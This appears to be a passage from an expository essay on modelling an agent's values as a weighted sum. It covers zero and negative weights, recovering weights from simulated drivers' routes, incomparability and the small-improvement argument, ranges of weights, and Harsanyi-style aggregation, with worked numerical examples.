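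A zero weight lets the agent choose an option that is not Pareto-optimal. With weights of 1 and 0, the options (5, 3) and (5, 1) both total 5, so the agent may choose (5, 1), although (5, 3) is just as good on the first value and better on the second. The agent loses nothing it cares about, but the choice is wasteful if it affects anyone who does care about the second value. Strictly positive weights guarantee a Pareto-optimal choice, because the worse option in such a pair always has the lower total. Such weights suit the companion paper, which assumes that all the values are worth promoting and expects software agents to follow Pareto-optimal policies.

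Excluding zero as a weight has a limited effect when the set of options is finite. A small enough weight on the second value then only breaks ties on the first, so the agent gives lowest priority to the value it was supposed to ignore. The effect is larger when scores on that value can vary widely. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, an agent gives up one unit of the first value for anything more than 999 units of the second, which an indifferent agent would never do.

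A recorded weight of zero can also be misleading, because a model without negative weights may record someone who opposes a value as indifferent to it.

### What a driver's routes reveal

An agent's behaviour may not show whether it cares about a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encountered this problem in Roadworld, a simulation based on 714 road segments in Shanghai, where every trip has the same destination. The simulation scores sustainability and efficiency, which again depend on fuel and time, and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. They put the three scores on similar scales and simulated ten drivers with different weights, each always taking the best route by those weights. They then tried to recover the weights from the driving, and repeated every experiment ten times.

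The learning system first learned to score each value from 7,000 comparisons of trips per value. It did this almost perfectly. With the drivers' true weights, the learned scores gave the right answer for all 1,000 test pairs. A second algorithm then adjusted the weights until they reproduced the original driver's behavior. It had more information than any real observer would, because the experimenters gave it the driver's complete policy instead of a sample of trips.

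The table shows five of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the recovered weights and learned scores gave the right answer for pairs of randomly selected trips.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
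| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

In every run, the recovered weights led to the same routes as the true weights, apart from ties. But they put about 15% on fuel for the first driver, who doesn't care about fuel at all. The recovered weights for the second driver were 0.127 for sustainability, which this driver ignores, and 0.178 for efficiency, which has a third of the total true weight, so you couldn't tell from these numbers which of the two the driver ignores.

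Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to a correlation between time and fuel. Cars in the simulation burn less fuel on faster roads, so the route that saves time usually saves fuel too. If the fuel score were always exactly twice the time score, weights of 0 on fuel and 1 on time would give every route the same total as weights of 0.25 on fuel and 0.5 on time, and no amount of data on drivers' routes could distinguish the two sets of weights.

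The correlation in Roadworld is weaker than that, but the drivers' choices also reveal little about their weights, because they always take the best route. Any weights that make the same routes best fit their behaviour equally well. In the paper's other experiment, simulated firefighters chose better actions more often but not always, so the frequency of their choices showed how much better one action was than another. The algorithm recovered their weights to within about 0.002. The firefighters had only two values to weigh, which may also have helped.

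The 95% figure for the first driver means that the recovered weights gave the wrong answer for about 50 pairs in 1,000. On the existing roads this is harmless, since the driver's routes don't change. But if a new road saved one unit of time, burned four extra units of fuel and was equally comfortable, the driver would take it, because it would raise the true total by 0.67. Under the recovered weights, the total would change by 0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145, so a car that had learned from this driver would avoid the road. To find out whether the driver cares about fuel, an analyst needs to see choices in which saving fuel takes more time, and there may be very few of these in ordinary traffic.

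### Options that tie

In a weighted sum, two options are equally good when their totals are equal. For the driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, the highway at (−2.1, −1.2) ties with routes at (−2.0, −1.4) and (−1.8, −1.8), since all three total −5.4. On a graph with one value on each axis, these routes lie on a straight line. Options with any other total lie on a parallel line, because the exchange rate between the values is the same everywhere. With three values the lines become parallel planes, and with more they become flat surfaces in a higher dimension. If the agent is indifferent to sustainability, the lines run parallel to the sustainability axis.

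Adding the square roots of two scores gives curved indifference lines, and ranking by the lower score gives L-shaped ones with corners where the scores are equal. Under lexicographic priority, two different lists of scores never tie.

A tie between two options gives more information about an agent's weights than a preference does. If a driver prefers the highway to the city route, that gives only an upper limit on the ratio of efficiency's weight to sustainability's, whereas finding the two routes equally good gives the exact ratio. Recording ties is therefore useful for a system that learns weights from people's answers.

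In the companion paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues record each comparison of two trips as 1 if the person prefers the first, 0 if the person prefers the second, and 0.5 if the person is indifferent. Their system turns the difference between the two totals into a number between 0 and 1 with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference))

Equal totals give 0.5. The driver's two routes, whose totals differ by 0.2, give 0.55, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores and weights to bring this number closer to the person's answer. An answer of 0.5 therefore brings the two totals together, while an answer of 1 keeps moving them apart with no stopping point, because the formula never quite reaches 1. The paper on individual agents instead uses graded answers, such as 0.55 or 0.95, which also show how much better one trip is than the other.

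Totals that a learning system has estimated almost never match exactly, so anyone who tests the system needs a tolerance. In the Roadworld and firefighter tests, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count two options as tied if their totals are within 0.04 of each other, which affects fewer than 7% of the comparisons. This is reasonable for marking a test, but it would be a poor rule for making choices. Suppose three options total 0.06, 0.03 and 0. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first is better than the third. An agent that treated near-ties as ties could move from one option to the next and end up with something clearly worse. (Policies can also tie exactly, as the delivery robots' did.)

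A more serious problem is that "no preference" is ambiguous. People may give this answer because two options are equally good or because they can't say which is better. A system that records 0.5 in both cases will infer a precise exchange rate from someone who has none. If it averages the answers of many people, 0.5 may mean only that half of them prefer each option.

### The small-improvement argument

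One way to tell these cases apart is to improve one option slightly and compare them again. In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a somewhat higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to.

This reasoning is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Ruth Chang later named it the *small-improvement argument*. Its premises, including one that usually goes unstated, are:

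1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law without it.
3. Law with a slightly higher salary is not better than music.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

If law and music were equally good, the second and fourth premises would make the better-paid legal career better than music, which contradicts the third. So law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good.

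Anyone who ranks careers by a weighted sum, with some weight on salary, has to reject one of these premises, because any pay rise breaks a tie between totals. The fourth follows from transitivity, which few people want to give up. The second is hard to deny if nothing else about the job changes, so the remaining candidates for rejection are the first and the third.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but we don't know which. If music is better by more than the extra salary is worth, for example, the third premise is true and the first is false. This is a good reply for careers, since nobody knows in advance how either would turn out. It is less convincing for someone who has eaten both porridge and cereal for years and still can't rank them, even when one comes with an extra spoonful of sugar, because it is hard to say what that person doesn't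 know.

A more popular reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one extra hair doesn't change that. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music, even after a small pay rise. On a common view of vagueness, borderline claims are neither true nor false. If so, the argument has premises that aren't true, such as the claim that law is *not* better than music.

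Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Gustafsson (2013) also thinks the argument fails because some comparisons may be indeterminate, though he rejects Espinoza's version of the objection. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on a controversial principle about comparisons, to which Gustafsson and others have found counterexamples.

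Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by simply deciding to call the man bald, and no further question remains. But simply declaring investment banking a better career than interior design doesn't settle which is better, so the difficulty isn't only about words. This argument is less effective against someone who says we resist arbitrary answers about careers because so much depends on them. If a large inheritance depended on whether a man was bald, his relatives might not accept an arbitrary answer either.

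Chang explains such cases differently. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that the options are comparable and that they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. We can imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. According to Chang, a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with every earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo.

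This resembles the sequences of goods in the debate about superiority, and a similar doubt applies, since comparability could fail at some step even though every step is small. The dispute makes little difference to a model of an agent's preferences, because the agent prefers neither option whether they are on a par or incomparable, and a small improvement to one doesn't change that.

### A range of weights

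A set of weighted sums can represent this pattern. Suppose an agent's two weights sum to one and the first can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if its total is at least as high under every weight in the range. Let A be (6, 2), B be (2, 6), and A+ be (6.5, 2), a slight improvement on A.

| First weight | A | A+ | B | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
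| 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.0 | A+ |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | A+ |

A and B are incomparable, because B has the higher total when the first weight is 0.4 and A has the higher total when it is 0.6. A+ is better than A under every weight, but it is not better than B, because B still has the higher total whenever the first weight is below about 0.47. All four premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true of this agent. A large enough improvement does make A comparable to B. Once A's first score rises to 8, its total is at least as high as B's across the whole range of weights.

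Giving each option an interval of totals, without keeping track of the weights, doesn't work as well. Joshua Gert proposed a rule of this kind, under which one option is better than another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) criticises the rule for violating basic requirements on comparisons. A's totals run from 3.6 to 4.4 and A+'s from 3.8 to 4.7. Because these intervals overlap, A+ wouldn't be better than A under the rule, even though it is the same option with a higher score on one value. Comparing the totals one weight at a time avoids this problem.

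In the proof that four conditions imply a weighted sum, the changes an agent considers at least as good as no change fill half the plane. Without completeness, they can fill a narrower wedge, which for this agent is about 157 degrees wide. Many half-planes contain this wedge, and each corresponds to one pair of weights in the agent's range. If the first weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the wedge shrinks to 90 degrees, and the agent prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both values and better on one. The proof also uses completeness to show that if a change is worth making, so is half of it, so anyone who drops completeness has to assume this separately.

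Economists have developed the same idea for gambles. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, constructed a counterpart to expected utility theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms. Aumann (1964) later withdrew the general form of one theorem, but the theorem still holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences. Two functions are enough for the agent above, because if one option's total is at least as high as another's at both ends of the range, the same is true everywhere in between.

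Truman Bewley applied a similar idea to uncertain beliefs in 1986. In his theory, a person has a set of probabilities and prefers one gamble to another only if it is better under all of them. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) shows that if preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, and the prizes meet a technical condition, an essentially unique set of utility functions represents them. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every utility function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility. These functions need not be weighted sums of the agent's scores, so a range of weights is a special case.

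None of these results settles the philosophical dispute. Someone who believes in incomparability can take the range as a full description of the agent's values. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can treat each weight as one way of making the word precise. The range can also describe an agent who has exact weights but doesn't know them.

The last reading does make a practical difference, because an agent that doesn't know its weights can average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the first weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. At the average, 0.5, A and B tie and A+ beats both, so the ranking is complete again. But this result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the agent fixes the second weight at 1 instead of making the weights add up to 1, the same two possibilities give a first weight of 0.67 or 1.5. The average is then 1.08, and A beats B without any improvement.

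Training an artificial agent with a single reward assumes that the designer can rank every pair of outcomes. This assumption, called completeness, excludes any goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this issue and says that such training also excludes *incommensurable* experiences, which share no common measure, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes the two, since we can rank two values without having a unit to measure both. Completeness alone rules out only incomparability, and the common unit comes from combining it with the other axioms of expected utility theory.

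### Choosing without a best option

An agent with a range of weights often has no best option. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent can reject A because A+ is better, but neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other. The agent therefore can't follow a rule that requires choosing the best option. Amartya Sen contrasts that rule with a weaker one that permits any option unless an available alternative is preferred to it. Under the weaker rule, the agent may take either A+ or B.

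This weaker rule can lead an agent to make itself worse off. An agent that has A+ may trade it for B, since neither is better, and may later trade B for A for the same reason. It ends up with a lower score on the first value and the same score on the second. Someone could then charge it a small fee to go back to A+ and repeat the trades.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that someone who gives up A+ for B has in effect already chosen B over A, and that taking A later is irrational only if the person still endorses the earlier choice. Chang argues that a costly change of direction can be rational in a hard case, and she objects to the vagueness account because it forbids such changes. Her view is easier to accept for a person who changes career once than for a program that might make the same exchange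 thousands of times a day.

A designer can prevent the cycle in three ways. The agent can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. It can also follow a principle Bewley proposed and keep what it has unless an alternative is better under every weight. It would then never exchange A+ for B, but an agent that started with B would keep B, so the outcome would depend on the starting point. Finally, the designer can pick one weight from the range and keep to it. This prevents cycles completely, but the agent must then treat A and B as exactly equal or treat one as better, which the range was meant to avoid.

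A range of weights can still settle some hard choices. The philosopher Caspar Hare describes a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. Let B+ be (2, 6.5), a slight improvement on B. The first gamble pays A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the second pays B on heads and A on tails. The two gambles' prizes are incomparable whichever way the coin lands, since A+ is incomparable with B, and B+ with A. But the first gamble's average scores are (4.25, 4.25) and the second's are (4, 4), so the first has the higher expected total under every weight. Hare also concludes that the agent should choose the first.

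## Agents who prefer to demote a value

An agent with a range of weights can be undecided about how much a value matters, but every weight in the range is normally zero or above. The agent may therefore care about the value a great deal, a little or not at all, but it can't want less of the value for its own sake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave out agents who do, and Roijers and colleagues define every weight as a positive number.

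An agent can choose an option that demotes a value without preferring to demote it. The driver who takes the slower highway to save fuel would be pleased if a new bypass cut five minutes from the trip without changing its fuel use, whereas a driver with a negative weight on efficiency would be sorry.

Real options rarely differ on one value alone, so this test is hard to carry out. The list of values may also be incomplete. Take a driver who likes short trips but likes scenery more, when nobody has scored the scenery. Let both scores be in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with true weights of 0.5 on efficiency and 1 on scenery. The pretty roads are slow, so the two scores correlate at −0.7. One more unit of efficiency then comes with 0.7 units less scenery on average, and a model that scores efficiency alone gives it a weight of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The driver looks like someone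 who wants to waste time. (A rule against negative weights would turn the −0.2 into a zero, which is also wrong, though less so.)

### Penalties and negative scores

The sign of a weight can be interpreted only once we know what a higher score represents. A rubric for marking medical advice might award 5 points for the right diagnosis and deduct 8 for a dangerous dose. The −8 is a negative weight on the feature "contains a dangerous dose", but the person who wrote the rubric wants safe advice. Awarding 8 points for "contains no dangerous dose" instead would raise every total by 8 and leave the ranking unchanged. Similarly, a weight of −1 on litres of fuel is equivalent to a weight of 1 on sustainability.

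A negative weight expresses a wish to demote a value only once a grounding has settled the direction of the scores, so that a higher score means by definition that the option promotes the value more. A negative score only records that an option demotes the value. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give each change from one situation to another a number between −1 and 1 for each value. In their example, a self-driving car loses 0.2 on safety when it goes from a safe state to an unsafe one and another 0.4 when it then has an accident. A rule of driving fast whenever the car is in a safe state averages about −0.22 on safety, against 0 for always driving slowly. Barez and Torr combine several values by taking a plain average, so every value has the same positive weight and demotion appears only in the scores.

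Surveys also produce negative correlations, which are easy to misread as negative weights. *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz's overview of a well-known psychological theory of values, describes how more than 35,000 Europeans responded to the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with the priority people gave to tradition. That correlation compares different people, whereas a weight describes what one person does with a score, so none of these people need have a negative weight on anything. Those who care most about tradition have a large positive weight on it, and they presumably give this freedom a low score on tradition.

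### Where the signs come from

Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum but does not determine the signs of its weights. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) work out which extra conditions determine them. Their results are about a society and its members, and the table restates them for an agent and its values.

| Condition on the agent's overall ranking | Weights |
|---|---|
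| Options that are equal on every value are equal overall (Pareto indifference) | Any sign |
| An option at least as good on every value is at least as good overall | Zero or positive |
| The same, and if it is also better on some value, it is better overall (strong Pareto) | All positive |
| An option better on every value is better overall (weak Pareto) | Zero or positive, and not all zero, given a further assumption |

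The results require that any score list between two possible lists also be possible. Allowing gambles guarantees this, because a coin toss between two options has the average of their utilities.

The second row is easy to see when two options differ on only one value. The option with the higher score can't be worse overall, so the weight on that value can't be negative. When scores always move together, no two options differ on only one value, and the sign of a weight means little. For example, if the second score is always twice the first score, s, then weights of 3 and −1 give a total of 3s − 2s = s, the same as weights of 1 and 0. De Meyer and Mongin therefore prove only that non-negative weights exist, and a modeller may still use a set with a negative weight that ranks the options identically.

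The further assumption in the last row is that at least one available option beats another on every value. De Meyer and Mongin show what happens without it. Imagine an agent whose options always tie on the second value and who always prefers the lower score on the first. No option is ever better on both values, so weak Pareto never applies and the agent satisfies it trivially. Yet the weight on the first value has to be negative. A modeller who assumes weak Pareto and nothing else about the options hasn't excluded people who want to demote a value. (With that assumption in place, weak Pareto is enough to yield the weighted sum too, without Pareto indifference.)

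Peter Fishburn had proved the result in the second row in 1984. Weymark had reached the same conclusions about weak and strong Pareto for gambles over a finite set of outcomes, in work that includes *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles* (1994). De Meyer and Mongin's proof does not require a finite set. They also apply the proof to beliefs, where the separate utilities belong to possible states of the world and the weights turn out to be the agent's probabilities for those states. A negative weight on a value makes sense, unlike a negative probability, so the reason for excluding it has to come from outside the mathematics.

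### Who is left out

The most obvious agents who prefer to demote a value are people who oppose it, and Schwartz's original survey lets respondents say so. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that respondents rate 57 items on a scale from 7, "of supreme importance", through 0, "not at all important", to −1, "opposed to my values". The scale therefore separates opposing a value from not caring about it. It has only one negative point because people used the positive side more often when Schwartz tested different layouts. That single point cannot record how strongly a person opposes a value, and Schwartz gives no percentage for how often respondents choose it.

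Schwartz's later questionnaires drop the negative answer. Each item describes a person who finds something important, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Somebody who thinks tradition does harm and somebody who never thinks about it can both truthfully tick "not like me at all". The European Social Survey uses the shortest of these questionnaires, which has 21 items. A system that took its weights directly from such answers would have no negative weights, even if its designers wanted to allow them.

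A reasonable person might reject some of Schwartz's ten values, such as power, which he defines as control or dominance over people and resources. An employee may want less dominance in the office even if nobody's pay, output or comfort depends on it.

A second group appears in research on *social value orientation*, the way people weigh their own outcomes against a stranger's. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* uses a common measure with nine questions. In each, the participant chooses one of three ways to give points to themselves and to an unknown person. One question of this type might offer:

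- 500 points each
- 560 for the participant and 300 for the stranger
- 500 for the participant and 100 for the stranger

Researchers call people who consistently choose the first kind of option prosocial, the second individualistic and the third competitive. Competitive people are usually the smallest group.

With a weight of 1 on their own points, participants choose the first option if their weight on the stranger's points is above 0.3, the third if it is below −0.3, and the second if it is in between. The individualists, who choose the second option, may therefore include people with a mild wish for the stranger to do badly. No non-negative weights, apart from two zeros, can explain the competitive choice of the third option, because it gives the participant no more than either of the other options and gives the stranger less.

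A competitor might care about being ahead and have nothing against the stranger. A weight of −0.5 on the stranger's points gives the same ranking as equal positive weights on one's own points and on one's lead. An experimenter can tell the two motives apart by letting people give up two of their own points to reduce the stranger's total by one. Anyone who does so narrows their own lead, so their motive is spite rather than a wish to be ahead.

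Other people want less of something only beyond a certain point, and neither a positive nor a negative weight can represent that preference. A parent might want schools to set five hours of homework a week, with satisfaction falling by the square of the distance from five. In a town where schools set between six and eight hours, satisfaction falls from −1 to −9, a slope of −4 per hour. A straight line through those two points predicts a satisfaction of 23 for a school with no homework, but the true figure is −25. In a town where schools set two to four hours, the slope for the same parent would be +4. The analyst therefore has to score the distance from the target, as with body temperature.

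### What a learner makes of an opponent

A system that can't use negative weights doesn't just miss the opposition. It can also misjudge how the person weighs everything else.

For example, a parent might judge schools on safety, exam results and tradition, and think tradition is bad for children. The parent gives these weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5, with all three scores measured in standard deviations. Safe schools tend to be traditional, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores. Exam results correlate with neither. A learning system receives the parent's totals for a large number of schools and looks for the non-negative weights that reproduce those totals with the smallest average squared error.

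The weight on tradition goes to zero, since any positive weight would make the fit worse. A school that is one unit safer is on average 0.6 units more traditional, which lowers the parent's total by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Because the system can't give tradition a negative weight, it lowers the weight on safety instead, from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The weight on exam results stays at 0.4. The best fit is (0.3, 0.4, 0), or about (0.43, 0.57, 0) once the weights are scaled to sum to one.

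So the learned weights represent an opponent of tradition as indifferent to it, and a parent who gives safety more weight than results as giving results more weight than safety. If two schools were equally traditional, but one was a unit safer and the other a unit better on results, the parent would choose the safer school, while the learned weights would rank the other higher.

The size of the error depends on the schools as well as on the parent. The order of the safety and results weights flips whenever safety and tradition correlate above 0.4. In a town where less traditional schools tended to be safer, with a correlation of −0.6, the same parent would get weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for results, or 0.69 and 0.31 after scaling. An analyst comparing the two towns would think that their parents disagreed about safety, even though their values are identical.

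The errors would also be hard to notice. If the scores are normally distributed, the learned weights choose the same school as the parent in about 79% of randomly drawn pairs, and a developer could easily attribute the other choices to noise. Learning from choices instead of totals doesn't help, because with normally distributed scores and a free overall scale, it produces the same ratio of 3 to 4.

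Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered their simulated drivers' preferences accurately, but none of those drivers had a negative weight, so the result doesn't show how the method would treat an agent who prefers to demote a value. In their companion paper on societies, they judge a model partly by its *representativeness*, which they define as one minus the share of comparisons that the model gets wrong, averaged over everyone. If one person in twenty were like the parent above and the model predicted everybody else perfectly, representativeness would still be about 0.99.

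### Dominated options

An agent with weights of 1 and −0.5 gives option (4, 1) a total of 3.5 and option (5, 5) a total of 2.5, so it chooses (4, 1), even though that option is lower on both values. A planner who had kept only the Pareto-optimal options would have discarded the agent's choice.

Roijers and colleagues require that more of one objective, with no less of the others, always raises the total. They find it hard to think of a rule that breaks this requirement without a "highly unnatural notion of reward". They also have a practical reason, which is that without this requirement or another assumption in its place, a planner can't discard any policy until the user's preferences are known, and working out every policy is likely to take far too long.

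The problem is more limited with a weighted sum, because each value still has a fixed weight. When the planner knows which weight is negative, it can reverse the sign of that score. The two options become (4, −1) and (5, −5), neither of which beats the other on both scores, and the usual methods apply again. When users differ in which values they oppose, the planner needs a separate set of options for each pattern of signs, and ten values have 1,024 patterns. Even then, it can drop any policy whose scores are an average of other policies' scores, since such a policy is never the only best choice, whatever the signs.

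### Should a model rule out negative weights?

One argument for excluding demoted values is that values are good by definition. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Barez and Torr also describe them as desirable goals, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat them as "different sources of good" in the companion paper. On this view, a parent who wants less tradition doesn't have tradition as a value. The parent has some other value, perhaps independence, that tradition gets in the way of.

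That is often a fair account of the parent's thinking, but it doesn't justify the restriction, because in these models the parent doesn't choose which values are on the list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from one list for everybody, and a list broad enough for a whole society will contain things that some of its members reject. Under the definition, tradition isn't a value for this parent, but that is no reason to record the parent as neutral about it.

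The Pareto efficiency that economists usually defend concerns people rather than values, so it can permit choosing (4, 1) when (5, 5) is available, even though that choice seems perverse. If everyone in a town gives the two values weights of 1 and −0.5, everyone prefers (4, 1), and a planner who insists on (5, 5) makes them all worse off by their own standards. Efficiency across values guarantees efficiency across people only if nobody wants less of a value.

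Harsanyi made a moral argument for excluding some preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he proposed leaving antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of social utility altogether. He argued that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin also defended filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision, as well as restricting its possible outcomes, for example through rights. A system that divides benefits among many people has good reason to ignore a competitor's wish for a stranger to get less.

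Pitis treats such people in the opposite way, assuming only Pareto indifference because he wants to allow for deviant preferences. If everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group should be free to choose the one the sociopath likes less. The sociopath's weight may therefore be negative, though a separate condition prevents any weight from being zero.

Harsanyi's remedy, which excludes the sociopath's malicious preferences and counts the rest, is more precise than a negative weight. As Pitis himself stresses, the weights in the theorem are the same for every choice, so if the sociopath prefers tea to coffee and nobody else minds, a negative weight makes the group serve coffee. Harsanyi's remedy would let the sociopath have tea.

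This gives little support to a blanket rule against negative weights on *values*. Harsanyi's examples are all wishes about how other people fare. A wish for a less traditional school or a less hierarchical office needn't be directed against anyone, but the rule excludes it along with the malicious wishes. The rule also fails to exclude some malicious preferences, because a person can put a positive weight on "dominance", or on the size of their lead over others, and do just as much harm. And a spiteful preference has to be detected before it can be filtered out, which a model without negative weights can't do.

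When a system combines many people's values, recording opponents of a value as indifferent is also unfair to them, because supporters still count at full strength. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 have a weight of 0.3 on tradition and 60 have a weight of −0.3. The average is −0.06, so on balance the town is slightly against tradition. If the system records the 60 as indifferent, the average becomes +0.12, and the town appears to support tradition even though most of its people oppose it.

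### Ways around the restriction

A designer who wants to keep non-negative weights can add a value that opponents of the demoted value favour. Schwartz's theory can help identify one, because it arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Tradition lies across from values such as stimulation, which stands for novelty and challenge, and Schwartz remarks that pursuing novelty is likely to undermine time-honoured customs. So the school model could also score novelty, and the parent who dislikes tradition could have a positive weight on novelty.

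How well this works depends on how exactly the two scores oppose each other. The table gives the best-fitting weights for the same parent under several arrangements, assuming that scores are normally distributed, that novelty is related to safety only through tradition, and that novelty is unrelated to exam results.

| What the learner may use | Safety | Results | Tradition | Added value | Agrees with the parent |
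|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of any sign | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.50 | none | 100% |
| No negative weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | none | 79% |
| Novelty added, correlation with tradition −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 | 81% |
| Novelty added, correlation with tradition −0.8 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 | 86% |
| Reversed tradition score added | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Any sign, then negative weights set to zero | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | none | 76% |

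A correlation of −0.5 barely improves on leaving novelty out, and safety still ranks below results. At −0.8 the order is right again, but one choice in seven is still wrong. Real opposites on Schwartz's circle are unlikely to do much better, because the circle describes which motives tend to conflict, and a school can keep its old customs while trying new things, or do neither. The new weight may also be untrue. This parent doesn't value novelty, but a system that treated the 0.33 as a real preference would recommend schools that change everything every year.

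Reversing the tradition score works for this parent, who then has a positive weight of 0.5 on "absence of tradition". But in a model with a shared grounding, the reversal also applies to the neighbours, and those who like tradition now need a negative weight. To avoid negative weights for everyone, the model has to include both the original score and the reversed one.

If the designer includes both tradition and its mirror image, requiring non-negative weights no longer restricts anything. A weight of 0.5 on the mirror image has the same effect as −0.5 on tradition, so the designer has in effect allowed signed weights. The weights also stop being unique, since 0.7 on the mirror image and 0.2 on tradition give the same totals as 0.5 and 0. Requiring at least one of the two weights to be zero removes this ambiguity.

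The advantage of Pareto-optimality is mostly lost too. Any two options that differ on tradition now differ in the opposite direction on its mirror image, so neither can be at least as good as the other on every value. De Meyer and Mongin use this situation in another of their counterexamples. When an agent's only two values are mirror images, no option is better than another on one value and at least as good on the other, so a condition about such options never applies. The agent's overall ranking can then depend on something unrelated to either value, in which case no weighted sum of the two can represent it.

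The last arrangement in the table lets the learner use weights of any sign while it infers what the person wants, and sets negative weights to zero only when the system acts. The parent's weights are then (0.6, 0.4, 0), whereas forbidding negative weights from the start gives (0.3, 0.4, 0). Zeroing them later preserves the parent's exchange rate between safety and results. For equally traditional schools, the resulting weights always give the same choice as the parent, while the restricted fit is wrong in about 11% of pairs.

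Over all pairs, the restricted fit does slightly better, at 79% against 76%. It undervalues safety, which makes it less likely to choose traditional schools. That suits this parent, but it happens only because safety and tradition are related in this town.

Scaling signed weights to sum to one can reverse the ranking. Weights of 0.2 and −0.5, for example, sum to −0.3, and dividing both by a negative number reverses the order of the options. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 0.7, preserves the ranking. A learner that allows negative weights will also sometimes estimate one wrongly, as with the driver and the unscored scenery, so a negative estimate is a reason to ask the person. The system can show them two options that differ only on that value, or offer an answer like the −1 in Schwartz's survey.

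Whether a system should set a negative weight to zero when it acts depends on whom it is acting for. If it is choosing a school for this parent's child, changing the parent's −0.5 weight on tradition to zero gives worse advice. A school that is 0.1 units safer and 2 units more traditional than another would score 0.06 higher with the altered weights, but 0.94 lower with the parent's own. If the system is acting for both a competitor and a stranger when it divides points between them, it has a good reason to ignore the competitor's negative weight on the stranger's share. It would have the same reason to ignore a positive weight on the competitor's lead over the stranger.

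## Which outcomes a weighted sum can select

Designers often use a weighted sum without believing that it describes anyone's preferences. They try many weightings, find the best option under each and show the results to whoever has to choose. Roijers and colleagues favour offering people a set of policies, because choosing among real alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. But a set built by varying weights contains only options that are best under some weighting, so it may leave out a good compromise.

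Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, (4, 4) always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5, so no such weighting selects (4, 4), even in a tie. As the weight on the first value rises from 0 to 1, the choice jumps from (0, 10) to (10, 0) at one half. Trying more weights around that point only locates the jump more precisely. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn designers that doubling the weight on a power station's output need not double the output.

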